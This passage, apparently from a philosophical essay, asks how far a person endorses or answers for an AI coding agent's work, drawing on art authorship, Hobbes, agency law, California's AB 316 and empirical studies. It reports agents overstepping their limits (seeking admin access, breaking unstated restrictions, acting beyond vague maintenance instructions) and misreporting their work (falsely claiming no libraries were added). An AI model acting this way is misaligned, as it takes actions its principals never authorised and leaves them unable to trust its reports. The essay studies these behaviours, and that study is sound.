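A programmer usually has more control over a coding agent's work than Allen had over his picture, since she can open the files and rewrite any line. She has less control over what the agent does while it works. Ginsburg and Budiardjo wrote in 2019 that even advanced machines were little more than faithful agents of the people who design or use them, and that a computer could not, for the time being, go on a "frolic of its own". An agent that needs only read access to billing data but tries to become an administrator comes fairly close to doing that.

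### Warhol's red self-portraits

In 1965 Andy Warhol reportedly gave the magazine publisher Richard Ekstract the acetates (transparent films used to make a silkscreen) for a self-portrait. A commercial printer then produced a series of pictures with red backgrounds, apparently without Warhol there. In 1969 Warhol signed one of them and dedicated it to the Swiss dealer Bruno Bischofberger. The art critic Richard Dorment described these events in the *New York Review of Books* in 2009. By then the Andy Warhol Art Authentication Board, which began its work after Warhol's death, had refused to recognise pictures from the series as his work, including the one he gave Bischofberger, although it agreed that he had signed and dedicated it.

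The board seems to have thought that a signature could not make up for Warhol's absence from the printing. On the acceptance view it could, at least for the picture he signed, because he had it in front of him and could have declined to sign it. Signing and dedicating a picture is also about as clear a sanction, in Irvin's sense, as there could be. The unsigned pictures are more doubtful. Warhol supplied the image, but if he never looked at the prints, he accepted at most the idea of having them made. On the plan view, his signature would make no difference. If the printer followed his instructions, he endorses every picture in the set. If the printer did not, signing one of them four years later could not bring it within the plan.

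A signature is also poor evidence of exactly what the signer accepted. Warhol may have admired the colour of the Bischofberger picture, or he may have hardly glanced at it and signed it as a favour to a dealer.

### What counts as accepting

Fileva points out that the second of Gover's two intentions depends on having an opportunity to act on it. Once it is too late to correct or renounce something, a person can feel only "passive joy or regret". A principal who learns that her agent has deleted a live database can regret the deletion, but she can no longer refuse it. So for actions that nobody can undo, acceptance has to come beforehand.

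She can be passive about reversible work too. If she leaves the agent's code as it is, she may have examined it and been satisfied, or she may not have looked at it. *Artwork Completion*, a reply to Gover about when an artist has finished a work, offers a way to tell these cases apart. It argues that a work is complete once the artist has acquired a disposition to leave it alone when it occurs to her that she could make significant changes. The disposition has to come from her own beliefs, desires and thinking. The artist might, for instance, imagine a few alterations and sense that the piece is better without them, even if she never tells herself that it is finished. By a similar test, a principal accepts a piece of code if she would leave it alone because of something she has noticed about it, and not only because she hasn't looked.

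O'Grady (2018), in *Art and Authority*, another review of Gover's book, objects that intending and ratifying each take longer than a moment and that it is hard to say when either happens. This seems true but not very damaging. *Artwork Completion* treats "complete" as a vague word, so there need not have been an exact moment when Géricault finished *The Raft*. Other people have to infer from what an artist did whether she had finished, with the help of manuscripts, letters and interviews. A programmer leaves a better record, because her system logs when she added the code. But the log dates only that act, and she may have made up her mind the day before, or not at all.

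A more troubling problem is that someone can accept a whole without accepting each part. People often sign contracts without having an opinion on every clause. Irvin would answer that, by convention, whoever exhibits a painting sanctions everything visible on the front of it. Without such a convention, a principal would need to accept the parts one at a time, which is impractical when an agent can easily change two thousand lines in an afternoon. A reasonable compromise is that she accepts a part if she knew it was there and knew enough about it to have had a reason for refusing it. Many parts of a long piece of work will fail that test.

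One approach is to calculate what share of the whole is hers. In *Man, Machine, and Masterpiece*, Jovanovska, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) tried this as a deliberate provocation, showing artists videos of ArtSplit, a mock-up that divides ownership of an image between the artist and the AI system. An artist who wrote a prompt and refined the result got 45%. One who wrote a prompt, uploaded reference images and accepted the result unchanged got 55%. The team chose seven kinds of contribution to measure, including prompting, sketching and refining, but accepting the result was not among them.

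Jovanovska and colleagues conclude that such figures do not fit the way artists understand creative intent and agency. Two experienced digital artists they interviewed beforehand were closer to the plan view, and held that whoever proposes the concept is the author. A percentage would also be of little use to a principal, because knowing that she endorses 45% of the code doesn't help when a fault turns up in one file.

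### A finished job that the principal has skimmed

The programmer in the earlier example gave her agent a written specification for an export function. The agent reports that the function is ready and that all the tests pass. She reads the report, runs the export once, looks at the spreadsheet, scrolls through the main file and adds the changes to her employer's product, all in four minutes.

She controlled the columns and the date order by specifying them. She accepted the sorting by surname, because she saw it in the spreadsheet and could easily have asked for something else. She scrolled past the line that processes the records a thousand at a time without taking it in, so she endorses that line on the plan view but not on the acceptance view. If she noticed that the agent had installed an outside library against her instructions and decided to keep it, she would endorse it on the acceptance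 view but not on the plan view, because it conflicts with the plan. If she never noticed the library, she would endorse it on neither view.

What she accepted also depends on the agent's report. If the agent mentioned the library in the last line, she knows that the library is there but perhaps not what it does or who maintains it, so she has accepted less than if she had looked it up. If the agent wrongly reported that it had added no libraries, she accepted a description that does not match the code. She might have caught the mistake by reading the code, though reviewers sometimes miss things.

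A colleague who discovers the library six months later will find the programmer's name on the change. By Irvin's standard, she may have sanctioned the library when she added it, just as a painter sanctions the crimson in the corner, if everyone on the team understands that whoever adds code stands behind all of it. The programmer may protest that she would never have agreed to the library. Both claims could be true, since she accepted it publicly but not knowingly.

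She might accept the unread parts in bulk, knowing that they exist and deciding that she can live with whatever is in them. If this counts as knowing acceptance, she endorses everything in the files, including things she would have rejected at a glance, and the requirement of knowledge hardly limits what she endorses. If it does not count, she endorses less the less she reads. A programmer who wanted to endorse as little as possible could then specify very little and stop opening the files, and her employer would probably object to that.

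## The view that she answers for everything done under her authority

On the authority view, a programmer answers for what her agent did with the job she gave it, whether or not she opened its files. Thomas Hobbes set out the basic idea in 1651 in *Of Persons, Authors, and Things Personated*, the sixteenth chapter of *Leviathan*. He took his terms from the theatre. An actor speaks and acts, on a stage or in a courtroom, and when his words and actions belong to someone he represents, Hobbes calls that person the author. Authority is the right to do an act, and an actor has it when the person who holds that right has commissioned or licensed him.

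An actor who makes an agreement by authority binds the author "no less than if he had made it himself", but only as far as the actor's commission goes. Anyone who deals with an actor without finding out what authority he has takes a risk, because if the actor has invented his authority, the agreement binds only the actor.

Hobbes used this to explain how a crowd can become a single political body, which it does when each member authorises the same representative. If they authorise him "without stint", each owns everything he does, but if they set limits, each owns only what he does within them. Nobody can foresee everything a ruler will do, so owning an act in this sense can't depend on having foreseen it.

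### Owning an act without knowing of it

Hobbes compares an action's author to the owner of goods. A woman owns the apples that fell in her orchard last night, even though she was asleep. If she sends her steward to market to sell them for whatever he thinks fair, she has sold them as soon as he shakes hands on a price, even before she hears about it. She can't get out of the sale by telling the buyer she would have held out for more.

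The sale is hers because she gave the steward the right to make it. She owes the buyer the apples, and he can hold her to the sale. We can't infer much from this about what she wanted or whether she drives a good bargain. She can be the author of a sale she knows nothing about, because Hobbes's author only has to have given the authority for an act and doesn't have to create anything.

If the steward also sells the orchard, Hobbes would treat the sale as the steward's own act. Who answers for an act therefore depends largely on what the commission covers, and a short instruction may not make this clear. For example, "Fix the failing tests" neither allows an AI agent to delete a test nor forbids it.

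Hobbes's rule for false authority is harder to apply to an AI agent. The rule makes an actor answer for whatever he does without a commission, which assumes that the actor is a person who can keep a promise or pay a debt. Hobbes considered people who act for things, such as the overseer of a bridge, but not things that act for people. If an AI agent exceeds its commission, the act is not the principal's under this rule, and there may be nobody who answers for it.

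### Authority in agency law

The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American common law, gives an agent actual authority when he reasonably believes, from what the principal has said or done, that she wants him to act as he does. The test depends on his reasonable understanding of her wishes, not on her exact words or private meaning. Zuck had actual authority to join LeWitt's fifty dots in a row if that was a reasonable way to read the instruction, even though LeWitt had meant something else.

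Apparent authority protects outsiders who reasonably believe that an agent has authority, if that belief can be traced to something the principal said or did. DeMott's *Agency Law in Cyberspace* describes a 1917 case in which Thomas Edison's company sent an agent to hire singers for recitals that would show how accurate its recordings were. The company had told the agent to make the singers' pay depend on what each recital earned, but he hired them on the ordinary terms, without that condition. The singers had no reason to suspect such a condition, which was unheard of in their business, so the court held the company to the agent's terms. Hobbes would have made the singers bear the risk that the agent had disobeyed his instructions.

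The outsider's belief still has to be reasonable. In a 2006 case that DeMott also discusses, a man bought disused railway cars by e-mail and paid with a cheque for about $115,000, which bounced. He had no position at Recovery Express, but the company had given him an e-mail address, so the seller sued it. The court ruled that an address was not enough, because otherwise a night watchman with a company address could make the same contracts as the president.

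A business that lets an AI agent write from a company address has probably not indicated to outsiders that the agent can buy railway cars. But if it puts the agent in charge of sales, customers may reasonably think the agent can set a price. Baker McKenzie's *United States Legal Accountability for AI Agents* (2026) suggests looking at the permissions, credentials, instructions and system access that a company gave its agent, and at how the company presented the agent's authority to others.

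An employer can also be liable for harm she never authorised. Under the American Law Institute's rules, she is liable for an employee's torts (civil wrongs, such as injuring someone through carelessness) if he commits them within the scope of his employment. That covers the work she assigned and other conduct under her control, but not an independent course of conduct that he never meant to serve any purpose of hers. If a delivery driver runs a red light and injures someone, his employer is liable even if she told him to obey every traffic law, because he was making her deliveries at the time.

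The plan view has no equivalent of this rule. Suppose the agent's export function silently drops one customer in every hundred. On the plan view, the programmer does not endorse the omission, because the specification called for every customer record. She does not endorse it on the acceptance view either, if she never noticed it. On the authority view, she answers for it, because she gave the agent the job of writing the function and the agent was doing that job, even though it did it badly.

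### Why an AI agent does not fit these rules

According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), principals who want to escape liability for an agent's acts usually argue that he was never their agent or that he exceeded his authority. For an AI agent, the first argument is correct by definition. A legal agent is a person who has agreed to act on the principal's behalf and under her control. A computer program is not a person and, as DeMott points out, cannot hold rights or owe duties, so legally it is the user's instrument, like a typewriter or a fax machine.

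Treating the program as the user's instrument doesn't necessarily help her. If it malfunctions, even in a way that neither she nor its designer expected, agency law gives her no special excuse. DeMott adds that a malfunction is not like the "frolic" of an employee who goes off on business of his own. If a human assistant who was asked to get read-only access to billing data tried to take over the whole account, his employer could at least argue that he had stopped working for her, but a user whose program did the same thing could not make that argument.

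In another respect, the user may be better off than an employer. An employer is vicariously liable for her staff only when one of them commits a tort, and a program can't commit one. Someone injured by a program would normally have to show that the user was careless or that the product was defective. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) imagines a founder who staffs a company with AI agents instead of people, and notes that it would be difficult to hold him vicariously liable for what they do.

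Legal scholars disagree about how to use agency law for AI agents. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) summarises Lior's proposal to amend the law to recognise programs as agents and to make the people behind them strictly liable, much as employers are. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, would not apply the law directly. They use it to identify harms, then look for ways to prevent them in the software, for example in the interfaces through which an agent reaches a shop. An engineer can prevent a program from spending more than a hundred dollars, even though the threat of losing wages wouldn't deter it.

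A court can also attribute an AI system's act to the user without calling the system her agent. On 4 August 2026 a federal appeals court ruled on Perplexity's AI-enabled browser, which can shop on Amazon for its users. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), the court held that the user, not the AI tool, "accesses" Amazon's website under the federal computer-fraud statute. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, reports that the court lifted a preliminary injunction against Perplexity and sent the case back for further proceedings. The court left that ruling in place in September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The ruling does not settle who pays if the browser orders the wrong thing.

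### What California's AB 316 rules out

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) added a rule to the state's Civil Code for lawsuits over harm allegedly caused by AI. Since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used the AI system may not assert that it "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". The bill's definition of AI covers systems with varying levels of autonomy, so it should include coding agents.

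The section does not bar any other defence. A defendant can still offer evidence about what caused the harm and whether anyone could have foreseen it, and can argue that another person or company was partly at fault. The plaintiff still has to prove her whole case. If the export function loses a customer's records and the customer sues, the programmer's employer can't blame the agent's autonomy but can argue that nobody could have foreseen the fault.

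The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) reports finding no defendant who had used the autonomy defence successfully, but it describes a similar attempt by Air Canada. The airline's chatbot told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could buy a full-fare ticket to his grandmother's funeral and claim the bereavement discount afterwards. The airline then refused the discount and argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay Moffatt $812.02 in damages and fees.

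Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, opposed an early version of the bill. They worried that courts might read it as a ban on any evidence about an AI system, including evidence of foreseeability and the fault of others. A later analysis, the California Legislature's *AB 316* (2025), records that the Senate amended the bill in September 2025 to clarify which defences and evidence it allowed.

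AB 316 is therefore narrower than the authority view. It removes one excuse but does not make a principal liable for everything her agent does, and a defendant who took proper care may still win.

### Setting an agenda and answering for it

Baum and colleagues offer a moral version of the authority view that does not depend on whether an AI agent counts as a legal person. The head of the research group can't check every e-mail her agent sends without losing the time it was supposed to save. If she only looks for patterns at the end of the week, the agent will already have turned the students away. Baum and colleagues would have her do much of the overseeing in advance, by writing what they call a normative agenda.

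The agenda sets out what the agent is for and which purposes take priority, what it may and may not do, what it should consider when the rules don't settle a case, and when it must hand a matter back to her. She might instruct the agent to treat supervision as important even at short notice, and to ask her before refusing the same student twice. Much of the content comes from her existing roles as a supervisor, a colleague and a member of an institution with rules on confidentiality, each of which brings duties she didn't invent.

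Later she compares the record of what the agent did with the agenda and revises the agenda. She may discover commitments that she had never thought to write down. In one of Baum and colleagues' examples, the agent forwards an unpublished manuscript to a researcher who has asked about it. It has a good reason for this and for each similar message that follows. But after half a dozen of them, confidential work has spread much further than she would have allowed, and she realises that she wanted a stricter rule than she had written.

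Suppose instead that the agenda was good and she inspected the record carefully, but a confidential draft leaked in a way that nothing in the record had suggested. Baum and colleagues think she still owes an answer to the person whose draft it was. They call this strict moral answerability because it holds even when she is not at fault.

The philosopher David Shoemaker would disagree. On his account, a person is answerable for a harm only if she had an opportunity, in the situation itself, to respond to the reasons against it, and she has no such opportunity when a leak is unforeseeable. Baum and colleagues, who include Maximilian Kiener, adopt Kiener's reply that she had an earlier opportunity when she decided what precautions to take against leaks. Taking precautions is a way of responding to the reasons against a harm, so she can fairly be asked about her precautions even if she could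 not have foreseen this leak.

How convincing this view is depends on how broadly the harm is described. Nobody can take precautions against something she can't conceive of, so the leak has to belong to a wider type of harm that she could have guarded against. "Leaks of confidential work" is a sensible type, but "bad results of using an AI agent" is so broad that it would make her answerable for practically anything. Baum and colleagues use her role to draw the line. As a supervisor she has to guard against neglecting her students, and as a colleague she has to guard against exposing unpublished work. This works well for the head of a research group, but someone who asks an agent to book a holiday has no comparable role, so it is less clear what she was supposed to guard against.

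### Four ways it can go wrong

Baum and colleagues distinguish four failures. A single mishap, such as the agent sending a confidential manuscript to a journalist, can illustrate all four.

If the group leader never mentioned confidentiality, that is a specification failure, and she answers for it. If she did mention it but the system could not turn her rule into something the agent could use, that is a translation failure. If the agent had the rule in usable form and sent the manuscript anyway, that is a compliance failure. The provider answers for translation and compliance failures because they come from how the system was built. If the agent had been sending out manuscripts for weeks while she left the record unread, that is an inspection failure. She answers for it unless the record was too poor for anyone to see the pattern, in which case the provider does.

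So the provider may have to answer for some of the acts for which nobody might be responsible under Hobbes's rule. But it may be hard to tell which failure occurred, because the provider will probably find the agenda vague and the group leader will probably think it was clear.

### Answering, being blamed and paying

The group leader owes an explanation to the colleague whose manuscript reached the journalist, just as she owed one to the student. The colleague may have reason to blame her only if her explanation isn't good enough.

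Baum and colleagues leave open the separate question of whether she also has to pay him. Employers regularly pay for accidents that were not their fault, and insurers pay for accidents they had nothing to do with. Hobbes also allows for this. He uses the word "surety" for a person who promises to meet an obligation if somebody else fails to, and treats her as a conditional kind of author.

People sometimes pay without waiting for a court. Desai and Riedl mention a businessman who used AI tools to run his online shop and deal with its customers. When the software quoted wrong prices, he honoured them, and he kept testing it to prevent more mistakes. He may not have been to blame for the first wrong price, but he had put the software in charge of talking to customers.

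A professional can also lose her licence, as two engineers did after the Hyatt Regency walkway collapse. Losing a licence is closer to blame than to payment, since a board that revokes one has usually found that its holder fell short of a standard. Strict answerability would be very harsh if it always brought all these consequences, but it is much easier to accept if it requires only an explanation.

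### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias gave the best-known objection its name in *The responsibility gap* (2004). We normally hold a person responsible for what a machine does only if she knew enough to predict its behaviour and had enough control to change it. The maker of a machine that learns may have neither the knowledge nor the control, because the machine's behaviour depends partly on what it learned after it was sold. The operator may lack them too. It also makes little sense to hold the machine responsible, so there may be nobody who is.

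AI agents seem to widen the gap. Mukherjee and Chang (2025), in *Stochastic, Dynamic, Fluid Autonomy in Agentic AI*, describe a user who asks an agent for a report on climate policy. The agent shifts the report's focus from the cost of cutting emissions to the ethics of adapting to a warmer world. The user reacts to the draft, the agent reacts to the user, and after a few rounds it may be impossible to tell which ideas came from whom. Mukherjee and Chang argue that this makes accountability diffuse.

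That is a serious difficulty for anyone who wants to calculate each side's share of the work. On the authority view, the calculation is unnecessary because the user commissioned the report and used it, so she answers for all of it. In the same way, the woman with the orchard answers for the whole sale without knowing how much of the price was due to the steward's charm.

Baum and colleagues respond to the responsibility gap by asking whether the principal's agenda and inspections were adequate to her role and to the risks. They don't require her to have controlled each act. Someone who delegates dozens of decisions an hour has deliberately given up that control, so a theory that requires it is bound to find nobody responsible. They expect too many answerable people rather than too few, because the provider may have to answer for the same harm.

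This seems right about who answers for what the agent does, but it doesn't show that somebody is always to blame, and Matthias could say he was asking about blame. If the group leader took every reasonable precaution and the provider built the system well, perhaps nobody is to blame. That may be hard on the colleague whose manuscript leaked, but people already live with accidents that are nobody's fault, and someone would still owe him an explanation.

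### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish has nearly the opposite worry. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. When the system fails, people blame the nearest human, who may have had very little control over it, and the system and its makers look better than they should.

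A programmer who reviews an agent's code could easily become a crumple zone, taking the blame for a failure she had little control over. Her employer may have chosen the agent, set its permissions and given her forty changes to approve in one morning. If one of those changes causes a disaster, the log will show that she approved it.

Baum and colleagues reply in part that one person's responsibility does not shrink when somebody else also has to answer. On this view, the provider cannot escape responsibility by pointing to the user. The reply does little for the user, who is still fully answerable and is probably easier to find. Distinguishing answerability from blame helps her more, provided that her manager and the public make the same distinction.

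The idea that whoever decides to use an agent must answer for that decision also helps her. Baum and colleagues accept that their scheme will fail if it demands too much of a person without supporting them, and that agendas and logs can come to give the appearance of control without any real control. They think people should put off using a system that nobody can properly oversee, and they doubt that current agents meet their conditions. The head of a research group can choose to put off using an agent, but a programmer whose employer requires her to use one cannot.

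Their account covers only a single human principal and would need more work to cover an institutional employer. But on the authority view, the employer is also a principal, because the agent works on its behalf and with permissions it granted. The programmer should have to explain her instructions and her review, and her employer should have to explain why she had only four minutes for that review. If a customer sued her in California, AB 316 would stop her from blaming the agent's autonomy, but she could still offer evidence that her employer was at fault.

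## How much of the result a short instruction settles

A short instruction leaves nearly all of the result unspecified, and the three views disagree mainly about that unspecified part. They hardly disagree about anything the principal wrote down and the agent did as she asked.

Suppose the manager of a small clinic asks an AI agent, in a short note, for an online booking page. The agent builds one with a box where patients type the reason for their visit, and the system never deletes what they type. The manager wanted a booking page, but it would be odd to say that she also intended to keep her patients' descriptions of their symptoms forever.

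### One action under several descriptions

The philosopher G. E. M. Anscombe, in *Intention* (1957), explained how somebody can intend what she does without intending everything that is true of it. One action can have many true descriptions, and the person doing it may know only some of them. Anscombe's main example is a man at a pump who is moving his arm up and down, pumping water and refilling a house's supply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret Anscombe* adds that he may also be making a funny shadow on the rock behind him.

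Anscombe would find out which of these he intends by asking him why he is doing each one. He intends to pump if he answers that he is doing it to fill the tank, but he doesn't intend to cast the shadow if he answers "I didn't know I was doing that". The things he intends form a series, because he moves his arm to work the pump and works the pump to fill the tank.

A 1965 paper by Anscombe, collected in *Metaphysics and the Philosophy of Mind* (1981), gives two smaller examples. In one, someone is happily using a pen until she learns that it belongs to Smith. She meant to use that pen, but when asked whether she meant to use Smith's, she says "Oh Lord, no!" In the other, you put a book down on a table. You mean to put it on the table but not in any particular spot, although it has to end up in one.

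The clinic's stored data resembles both examples. A system has to keep data for some length of time, just as a book has to land somewhere, so the agent had to choose a period. The manager intended to get a booking page but didn't intend any particular period. If she doesn't mind how long the data stays, keeping it for ever is like the spot where the book landed, but if she is horrified when she finds out, it is more like Smith's pen. We can't tell which from what she intended, because she didn't intend it in either case.

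Anscombe also imagines a man going round town with a shopping list. If butter is on the list and he buys margarine, the mistake is in what he bought, and he can't fix it by changing the word on the list. He can make this kind of mistake only about what the list specifies. If the entry is "something for lunch", he can bring home sardines that nobody wants without making this kind of mistake.

A director who cannot see his building site is closer still to the clinic manager. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's version, he gives orders for every little thing anyone does, so if all goes well he knows what is happening without any reports. The clinic manager gave only one broad order, for a booking page, so she knows little more than that there will be one.

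She can still be responsible for the data. *Anscombe's Intention*, a University of Notre Dame teaching page, points out that when we hold someone responsible, we ask whether she knew, or should have known, that a description was true of what she was doing. A clinic manager probably should have known that a booking page would store something about her patients.

### Two hundred decisions about a booking page

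The decisions behind the page fall into four groups. The manager stated some of them in her note, such as showing each doctor's free appointments and sending a confirmation by email. Convention settles many more. Two patients can't book the same appointment, the calendar doesn't offer past dates, and the page works on a phone. Any competent web developer would do these things without being asked.

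The remaining decisions are open, because neither the note nor convention settles them. The manager would accept some of the agent's choices if asked, such as the shade of blue on the buttons or the names of the database columns. She would reject others, for example letting the receptionist read every patient's reason for visiting, or naming the type of clinic in a reminder that pops up on a patient's phone.

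The boundaries between these groups are vague. A developer who specialises in medical privacy might regard a deletion date as ordinary good practice, which would put it with the conventions.

These invented numbers illustrate how the views differ. Suppose the page involved 200 decisions. The manager stated 10, convention fixed 90 and the other 100 were open. She would care about 20 of the open ones if she knew of them, and would be happy with whatever the agent did about the other 80. Suppose the agent followed all 10 instructions and all 90 conventions. By luck or good judgement, it settled 12 of the 20 as she would have wished and 8 in ways she would reject, including keeping the data for ever.

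| Kind of decision | Number | Plan view | Acceptance view, before she looks at the page | Authority view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She stated it | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Convention fixes it | 90 | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| Open, and she would accept it if asked | 92 | 92 | 0 | 92 |
| Open, and she would reject it | 8 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Total that she endorses | 200 | 200 | 10 | 200 |

On the plan view, she endorses all 200, because the finished page carries out her plan and nothing in the plan rules out the 8. On the acceptance view, she starts with the 10 she stated and adds others as she looks at the page. One could also count any conventions she knew about and was relying on, which would bring the total to 100 at most.

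The figure is also 200 under the authority view, but the two views differ on mistakes, as they did with the export function that dropped customers. If the confirmation e-mails never arrive, the figure drops to 199 under the plan view and stays at 200 under the authority view.

It seems harsh to say that the manager endorses the 8 choices she would reject, so a defender of the plan view could read her unstated wishes into the plan and lower the total to 192. It also seems pedantic to say that she doesn't endorse an ordinary calendar, so a defender of the acceptance view could count whatever she would have accepted if asked. That adds 90 and 92 to the original 10, which also makes 192.

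The drawback of this agreement is that both totals now depend on how she would answer questions that nobody asked her. Even if I would have lent you my car had you asked, it doesn't follow that I have lent it to you. The drafter of a LeWitt location drawing at least had a sentence telling him to choose the positions, but the manager told the clinic's agent nothing about most of the 92.

The count also gives equal weight to a decision about a column name and one about a patient's medical details. Even with a total of 192 out of 200, or 96%, any one of the other 8 could do more harm than the 192 do good. People who work from instructions have long known that a gap can be as dangerous as an error. The drawings for the Hyatt Regency walkways, for instance, omitted some of the loads.

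### How well a model guesses what nobody wrote

The example assumed that the agent got all 90 conventions right. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured how often language models meet requirements that the prompt doesn't state. They drew up 20 plausible requirements for each of three jobs: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. Each prompt stated 10 of the 20, in rotation, so they could compare how often a model met a requirement when the prompt included it and when it didn't.

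The three models they compared guessed an unstated requirement in 41.1% of cases. A requirement counted as guessed if the model met it at least 98% of the time. The rate was 70.7% for requirements about format, such as starting with a summary, and 22.9% for requirements that apply only in certain circumstances, such as warning a traveller about the weather. A rule like "delete the reason for the visit six months after the appointment, unless the patient has complained" also applies only in certain circumstances.

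The guesses also changed when the models did. Yang and colleagues compared successive versions of two families of models and found that performance on 5.9% of unstated requirements fell by more than 20% after an update, almost twice the figure for stated ones. One update to GPT-4o made it 48% less likely to produce text that a reader could skim. If the clinic manager sends the same note to a newer model next spring, she may get a page that follows slightly different conventions, because some of what she thinks of as convention is the vendor's current default.

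She can't entirely avoid this by writing everything down. As the list of requirements grew longer, the models' accuracy in following them fell by as much as 19%. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones very likely guess better and handle longer lists. She would still have to think of 200 decisions and spend a long time writing them out.

### What passes the tests and what a maintainer would accept

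Programmers can state some of what they want as tests, which the agent can run. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) shows how much those tests leave out. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, recruited four maintainers from three open-source projects. Maintainers decide which changes a project accepts. The four reviewed 296 changes that AI agents had written to fix reported bugs, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one. All but 31 of the changes had passed the automated tests.

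The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests, even after METR allowed for inconsistency in their decisions. Often the code worked but was verbose or ignored the project's standards. These conventions belong to a particular project, so a model can't simply learn them from code in general. Other changes broke something elsewhere or did not really fix the fault, which means the tests had not fully specified the problem.

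METR doesn't take this as proof that the agents were incapable of better work. Each had a single attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor would normally get comments and try again. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025.

To measure how inconsistent the maintainers' judgments were, METR also mixed in 47 changes that people had written and the projects had already accepted. The maintainers would have accepted only 68% of them. This makes it hard to count what a principal "would accept if asked". The clinic example had exactly 92 such decisions, but a real manager might accept a choice on Monday and reject it on Thursday, or accept it from one agent and not from another.

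### Agents that ask and agents that guess

The agent could also ask her. If it asks how long to keep the data and she says six months, she has stated that decision too, and she endorses it under all three views.

Older models seldom asked for clarification, even when they could detect ambiguity. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) tested ten of them, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on a thousand questions, more than half of which were ambiguous. "Who played Annie?", for example, has different answers for the films of 1982, 1999 and 2014. When told to judge whether each question was ambiguous, most models identified well over half of the ambiguous ones. When just given the questions, they nearly always answered. The models that asked for clarification most often did so for only about 5% of ambiguous questions.

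Newer agents ask for clarification a little more often. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) removed details from research questions and gave the resulting questions to three agents that search the literature and write reports. With the vaguest questions, an agent built on GPT-5.4 asked for clarification 13–18% of the time, depending on the set of questions, and the other two did so at most 2% of the time. The agents usually showed no sign of noticing that details were missing. When Wen and colleagues deleted "post-tonsillectomy" from a question about using a drug to treat bleeding, one agent wrote mainly about patients who were coughing up blood. Its report was a reasonable answer to the question it received but scored half as well on what the original question had asked for.

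The most worrying gaps concern what an agent must not do. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used seven versions of each of 48 computer tasks. One version gave full instructions, and the other six left the goal, the background information or the restrictions vague or missing. The study ran every version three times with each combination of five models and four harnesses, for a total of 20,160 runs.

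With full instructions, the agents completed 77.0% of the tasks and kept to the restrictions 98.7% of the time. When the instructions left out the restrictions, the agents completed 77.5% of the tasks but kept to the restrictions only 4.7% of the time, and no run did both. This low compliance is partly by design, because each task came with tools that would break the restrictions and the agents had no way of knowing what the restrictions were. But because the completion rates were nearly the same, a principal who checks only whether the job is finished would not notice the drop in compliance.

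Agents asked for clarification in about a tenth of the incomplete versions with three of the harnesses and in about a quarter with the fourth. Nobody answered them, so Huang and colleagues estimated what would have happened if every question had got a full reply. The share of runs that finished the job within the rules would have risen by about 24 percentage points where the goal was missing, but only about 3 where the restrictions were missing. This is presumably because an agent has to stop and ask when it doesn't know what to make, but has no reason to ask about a restriction it hasn't heard of.

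In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents routine maintenance jobs, such as deleting old branches or rolling back a release, and varied how clearly the instruction identified the action and its target. A vague instruction might mention only "the old one" when several things fitted that description. In runs where the agents acted, they chose the wrong object or went further than necessary 56–68% of the time, depending on the agent and model. They were only slightly more hesitant when there were signs that a mistake could affect a live system. The researchers had switched off the prompts that ask for permission, so only the agents' own judgement could stop them. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that its agents had also sometimes read routine instructions as wider permission.

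On a strictly literal plan view, the principal endorses nearly all of this because she never mentioned the restrictions. On the authority view, she is responsible for whatever was part of the job, and saying she had assumed the agent would ask would be a poor explanation.

Agents can be trained to ask. *CLEAT* (2026) describes one that asked for clarification on 85.6% of the vague instructions in a standard set and correctly judged whether an instruction needed clarifying 84% of the time. *Asking What Matters* (2026), a study of software tasks, warns that surplus questions waste the user's effort without improving the result. The clinic manager would want an agent to ask about the 20 open decisions she cares about rather than all 100, but the agent would have to know which 20 those are.

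The clinic manager may not know either. Wen and colleagues collected 203 questions that three junior researchers had asked a research agent and then rewritten because the first answer was unsatisfactory. In 176 cases the final version added information, most often about the scope of the question. The junior researchers may have had some of these requirements in mind from the start without mentioning them, but others probably occurred to them only when they saw a wrong answer. Similarly, if an agent asks her whether receptionists should see the reason for a visit, she may say yes without much thought and change her mind when she sees it on the screen at the front desk.

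### Leaving it vague on purpose

So far the manager has been vague because she was busy or hadn't thought of something. People can also be vague because it suits them. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) studied this with a game in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*. A participant rolls a die ten times and reports the results, earning one cent for a reported 1, two cents for a 2, and so on up to six. Nobody can check the rolls, so participants can earn more by reporting higher numbers than they rolled.

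Köbis and colleagues divided 597 people into four groups. In the group that reported their own die rolls, about 95% were honest. The other three groups had to leave the reporting to a machine. One group wrote a rule for each of the six possible rolls, and about 75% wrote honest rules. Another chose one of three sets of example reports for the machine to learn from, and about 50% chose the honest set. The last group set a dial that ran from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit", and only about 15% chose honesty. In a second experiment, 801 people could choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their results were almost the same as in the first experiment.

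Köbis and colleagues think people cheat less when they have to see themselves as cheats. People who write "if the die shows 1, report 6" can't avoid noticing that it is a lie, whereas turning a dial towards profit only expresses an interest in money.

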